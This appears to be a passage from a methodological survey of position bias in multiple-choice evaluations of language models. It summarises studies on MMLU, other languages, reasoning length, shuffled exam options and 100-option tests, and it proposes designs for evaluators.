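How biased current models are partly determines whether an evaluator needs one run per question or four. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this bias by moving every correct answer in MMLU to A, then to B, C and D, and running eight models on all four versions. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each model answered about 56,000 prompts in each style.

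These runs used four prompt styles. The model either answered directly with a letter or first received the instruction "Let's think step by step", and in both cases the prompt contained either no worked examples or five. No model used a separate thinking mode. The table gives the position gap in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
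|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Some of each gap is noise. With four independent estimates, the highest exceeds the lowest by about two standard errors on average, and by more than 3.6 only one time in twenty. For a model that scores 80% on 14,000 questions, the standard error is 0.34 points, so noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.7 points, and rarely one above 1.2. The actual noise is smaller because the four versions share their questions. Nearly all the gaps in the table are therefore too large to be noise alone, but those of 1.0 and 1.1 points could be.

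Step-by-step reasoning made the clearest difference. Without worked examples, it lowered the eight models' average gap from 8.0 points to about 3.5, but the gap stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The worked examples had mixed effects. With them, Qwen3 1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. The five examples came from an existing collection, and Li and colleagues note that the answers in such examples may fall on some letters more often than others. A small model could have copied that pattern, as several did in the experiment with random words. The researchers call the examples' influence on the two largest models marginal. That fits the results for direct answers, but adding examples to the step-by-step prompt raised GPT-5.2's gap from 3.6 to 8.1, the largest in its column.

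They also conclude that larger models are less biased, but an evaluator can't infer a model's bias from its parameter count. Much of the support for their conclusion comes from Qwen3 1.7B, which is far smaller than the other models. Averaged over the four styles, Qwen3 32B had a gap of 3.8 points, below GPT-5.2's 4.4 and DeepSeek-V4's 4.6. Qwen3 30B, which is almost the same size as Qwen3 32B but uses only part of its parameters for each token, averaged 8.2.

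### Larger gaps outside English

For the other languages, Li and colleagues took 25 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 1,425 questions per language, and used the step-by-step prompt without examples.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
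| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

With only 1,425 questions, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 2.2 points at 80% accuracy, and a gap above 3.8 points only one time in twenty. DeepSeek-V4's gaps in the four other languages are all small enough to be noise, but GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap in Chinese and most of the smaller models' gaps are too large to be noise.

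Some of the largest gaps appear in only one language. Qwen3 32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than 4 in every other language. A preference for one position might cause this, but so might the scoring program, which accepted only an exact match with the right letter. If the model wrote one of the letters differently in Arabic, the program would have marked correct answers at that letter as wrong. Reading a few dozen replies would show which explanation is right, and an evaluator who finds a jump like this should do so before calling it position bias.

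### Whether longer reasoning adds bias

Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, as nearly immune to position bias. Their evidence comes from two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased with its thinking mode on. DeepSeek-V4 showed so little bias without thinking that there was little to reduce, and its accuracy was lower with thinking on.

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) seems to contradict them. It covers thirteen reasoning configurations and reports that position bias rises with the length of the reasoning. On its measure of bias, the full DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.019 over all questions and 0.071 on the quarter with the longest reasoning.

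The two findings can both be true, because they compare different things. Li and colleagues compared the same questions with and without thinking. The other result compares questions that received long reasoning with questions that received short reasoning, and models tend to reason longer about hard questions. Suppose the invented pool has 150 easy transcripts and 50 hard ones, with these position gaps:

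| Transcripts | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning | Length of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 easy | 4 points | 0 points | short |
| 50 hard | 20 points | 8 points | long |
| All 200 | 8 points | 2 points | |

Here reasoning reduces the bias on both kinds of transcript, but the bias is larger where the reasoning is longer. The DeepSeek-R1 figures would fit this pattern, since they show little bias overall and more in the longest quarter of transcripts.

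A model's first guess can also affect how long it reasons. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, and reflect excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with it. If the first guess depends on the order of the options, it could cause both the long reasoning and the biased answer.

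*Value Leakage* (2026) examines a different bias, the effect of models' own values on their numerical estimates. In most of the models, longer reasoning went with less bias, and in Claude Opus 4.7 this held for 8 of 9 estimation questions. But most models also reasoned longer and made more estimates when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold. Because the length of the reasoning depended partly on the first estimate, the correlation doesn't by itself show that longer reasoning reduced the bias.

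*More Thinking, More Bias* also includes a truncation experiment, which changes the length of reasoning directly by cutting it short. This is better evidence than a correlation if the early and late cuts are made to the same pieces of reasoning. Otherwise, the late cuts come mostly from long reasoning, and so again from hard questions.

Experiments that set the amount of reasoning in advance have not found that bias steadily rises or falls with more reasoning. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of models that grade texts by choosing a score from a list. For GPT-OSS 20B on one dataset, the chi-square value for position bias fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave models from four families thinking budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, over 12,350 calls in all.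 No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned more. That experiment tested the kind of cognitive biases psychologists study in people, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of option order.

The evidence suggests that some reasoning usually reduces position bias on questions with a right answer, and that very long reasoning is often a sign of a hard question. Extra length might still add some bias of its own. To test this, an evaluator could assign each transcript in the invented pool a random limit on reasoning, so that the limits are unrelated to difficulty, and then ask each transcript's question under its limit with the correct answer at each position.

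### Strong models on professional exams

Ku ran eight reasoning models on 1,037 law school admission questions, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. Accuracy did not change significantly for any model. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
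| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |

Ku also showed equivalence within 2 points for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the original answer arrangement evidently did not inflate their scores on this exam.

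It is weaker evidence that the models have no position bias. A biased model can score the same before and after a shuffle if the correct answers are evenly spread across positions both times. GPT-5 also missed only about 12 of the 1,037 questions, and position bias is hard to detect in a model that almost always answers correctly.

After the answer positions were shuffled, the two small models switched between right and wrong on 25% and 30% of the questions. Ku attributes this to randomness because the changes went equally in both directions. In another of Ku's experiments, the 7B model answered each question five times and gave the same answer every time on only 35% of them, so many of the changes would probably have happened without shuffling.

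Turning off thinking lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. Ku tested this separately from the shuffling. Moving the correct answers while thinking is off would show whether thinking keeps these models steady across answer positions. The additional errors would also leave more room for a bias to appear.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested whether three closed models copy the position of the answers in worked examples. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 100 medical exam questions, and each question followed three examples whose correct answer was B. When the correct answer to the real question was in another position, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Their accuracy in this condition was 1 to 10 points higher than at baseline, whereas copying would have lowered it.

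These models still followed some irrelevant cues. When a hint in the prompt named a wrong option as correct, they followed it 74% to 85% of the time. They ignored a pattern in three examples, whereas the small open models copied from five examples on random words. This difference could come from the models or from the questions, because the models mostly knew the answers to the medical questions, while the random-word task had no correct answers. Finding out which would require testing these models on questions they cannot answer.

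### Choices without a right answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used questions that have no correct answer. A typical prompt offers one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model has to reply with a letter. The choice depends on how much risk one is willing to take.

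The twelve models almost never chose a portfolio that was worse in both respects, and they ranked the portfolios without contradictions. But moving an option to a different position could change the value a model gave it.

The models had to give the letter immediately, so these results describe choices made without written reasoning. Reasoning might not make portfolio choices as much more consistent as it made most models' answers on MMLU, because it can't provide evidence that one portfolio is correct.

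Buchanan and Foster also observe that a change in the strength of a model's preference shows in its choices only when the model is nearly indifferent. Moving an option may raise its value by the same amount in every question, but this changes the choice only if the options were already close in value.

### Why close options expose the bias

The same reasoning connects the choice of distractors with position bias. Suppose a model's position bias favours the first of two options by 2 to 1, regardless of their text, and the text favours the key by r to 1. As in the statistical model behind PriDe, these odds multiply. When the key is first, the odds in its favour are 2r to 1, so the model is right with probability 2r/(2r + 1). When the key is second, the odds are r to 2, so the probability is r/(r + 2).

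| Distractor | r | Accuracy with the key first | Accuracy with the key second |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers in French | 50 | 99% | 96% |
| loses track of what it said earlier | 5 | 91% | 71% |
| praises the user's work more than it deserves | 1.5 | 75% | 43% |
| tells users that their views are right | 1 | 67% | 33% |

The preference for the first position is the same in every row, but the gap grows from about 3 points to about 33. A position gap therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. GPT-5.2's 3.6-point gap on MMLU is a poor guide to its gap on the invented pool, where a search chose close distractors.

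The gap is widest in the last row, where the distractor is a near-duplicate of the key. An evaluator who finds a large position gap after switching to closer distractors should first check the questions whose results depend on answer order for distractors that are also correct.

### Bias under increasing uncertainty

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino made the same questions progressively harder to decide. They took 7,609 Italian reading questions and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to each. Models chose between the right and wrong answers, first with the passage that contains the answer and then without it. In a third version, both options were irrelevant to the question, and the researchers arbitrarily treated one as correct.

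They also used 807 pairs of real arguments from an online forum. In each pair, one reply had changed the mind of the person who started the discussion, and the other was the unsuccessful reply most similar to it, judged by the words they shared. The models had to pick the persuasive one without seeing the original post.

The table shows accuracy with the key first minus accuracy with the key second. A positive number means the model did better with the key first.

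| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Two irrelevant options | Similar arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9 | +37 | +54 | −35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1 | +3 | −18 | −52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1 | −12 | +42 | −64 |

For every model, the accuracy gap between the two answer positions grew as the questions became harder to decide. Three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that the growth is exponential, as Labruna and colleagues describe it. Invalid replies, which count as wrong, also widen some of the gaps. Without the passage, Llama gave invalid replies to 27% of the questions when the correct answer was second and 7% when it was first.

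More guessing explains only part of the growth. In the previous section's simple model, where a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses by position, dividing the difference by the share of guessed questions should give the same number in every condition. For Gemini 1.5, the result is 13 points with the passage, 25 without it and 35 with irrelevant options. Models evidently have partial knowledge of many answers, and the less they have, the more position affects their choice, as in the table of odds.

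The direction of the bias was less predictable than its size. Phi-4 did better with the correct answer second when the passage was missing, but favoured the first of two irrelevant options. A correction based on meaningless options, such as the random strings of letters that *SCOPE* uses to estimate position preference, would push Phi-4's answers the wrong way on the real questions.

On the similar arguments, all five models leaned towards the second option. Labruna and colleagues suggest this is because in online discussions a stronger argument often follows a weaker one to rebut it. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy was between 50% and 62%, so the models could hardly tell the arguments apart. The missing post contributed to that, and similarity may have too. Testing dissimilar pairs from the same forum would have separated the two causes.

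### One hundred options

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, varied the difficulty of the distractors while keeping the same correct answers. A model sees between 4 and 100 Korean sentences and has to find the only one with a spelling or spacing error. For each of the 30 sentences with errors and each number of options, Lee and Son ran 1,000 trials, drawing new distractors and shuffling the positions every time.

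They drew the distractors either from an easy pool or from a full pool that also contained longer and more complicated sentences. They measured bias towards the start of the list as the share of answers that fell on the first ten options minus the share of correct options that were there.

| Model | Accuracy, 4 options, full pool | Accuracy, 100 options, full pool | Lean to first ten of 100, easy pool | Lean to first ten of 100, full pool |
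|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 0 points | 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 72% | 0 points | 3 points |
| A.X 4.0 | 89% | 57% | 0 points | 1 point |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 93% | 21% | 9 points | 53 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81% | 14% | 2 points | 31 points |

HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE showed strong position bias with harder distractors, but little or almost none with easy ones. Both the easy and hard versions had 100 options, so the distractors must be responsible. Neither model had looked weak with four options.

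Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, by contrast, stayed almost evenly spread across 100 options, even though its accuracy fell from 98% on the easy pool to 72% on the full one. Harder distractors can therefore lower a model's accuracy without making it favour certain positions. A.X 4.0 did not favour the early options, but it chose one of the last twenty 23% of the time, which a measure based on the first ten would miss.

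Lee and Son tested one alternative explanation, long prompts, by adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text. The accuracy of the Gemini models and A.X 4.0 changed little. But on the easy pool, HyperCLOVA X Think's results differed by up to 47 points depending on the added text, so something other than the distractors clearly affects that model too.

The dashed format of Nowak and colleagues increased stability on average in every test except the ten-option benchmark MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has both harder distractors and more of them than MMLU, so we can't tell from this result whether their difficulty or their number is responsible.

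### Varying similarity and position together

None of these studies combines embedding similarity with the position of the correct answer on an ordinary four-option test. Lee and Son come closest, but they rated difficulty by features such as sentence length and grammatical endings. *SCOPE* moved similar distractors away from the correct answer but did not compare them with dissimilar ones.

An evaluator could do so by extending the earlier comparison of near and random distractors on the 200 invented transcripts. A person first checks both sets for distractors that are also correct. The model then answers every question with the key at A, B, C and D, using the four balanced orders described earlier. This takes 200 × 2 × 4 = 1,600 answers. Repeating one order for each set adds 400 more and shows how often answers change by chance.

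The main result is how much more the key's position matters with near distractors than with random ones. Suppose that with near distractors, the model gets 40 of 200 transcripts right only with the key at A and 16 right only with the key at D, a difference of 12 points. With random distractors, the counts are 10 and 6, a difference of 2 points. Near distractors have then raised the effect of position by 10 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if the two sets of results are independent. A 5-point increase would be easy to miss with 200 transcripts. The evaluator would need about 1,100 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

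An increase in the gap could mean that similar distractors reveal a fixed preference, as in the table of odds, or that the model relies more on position when it is unsure. Letter probabilities can be used to tell which. In the two-option example, moving the key from first to second place divides the odds in its favour by four, however close the distractor is. If the odds change by the same factor with near and random distractors, the preference is fixed, and a correction such as PriDe should work on both sets. If the factor is larger with near distractors, a preference estimated on easy questions would under-correct the hard ones.

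The result would apply only to the model tested. The newest models in these direct tests of answer position were GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and the experiments on uncertainty used older or smaller models. Later models need to be tested separately, on questions hard enough that they get a fair number wrong.
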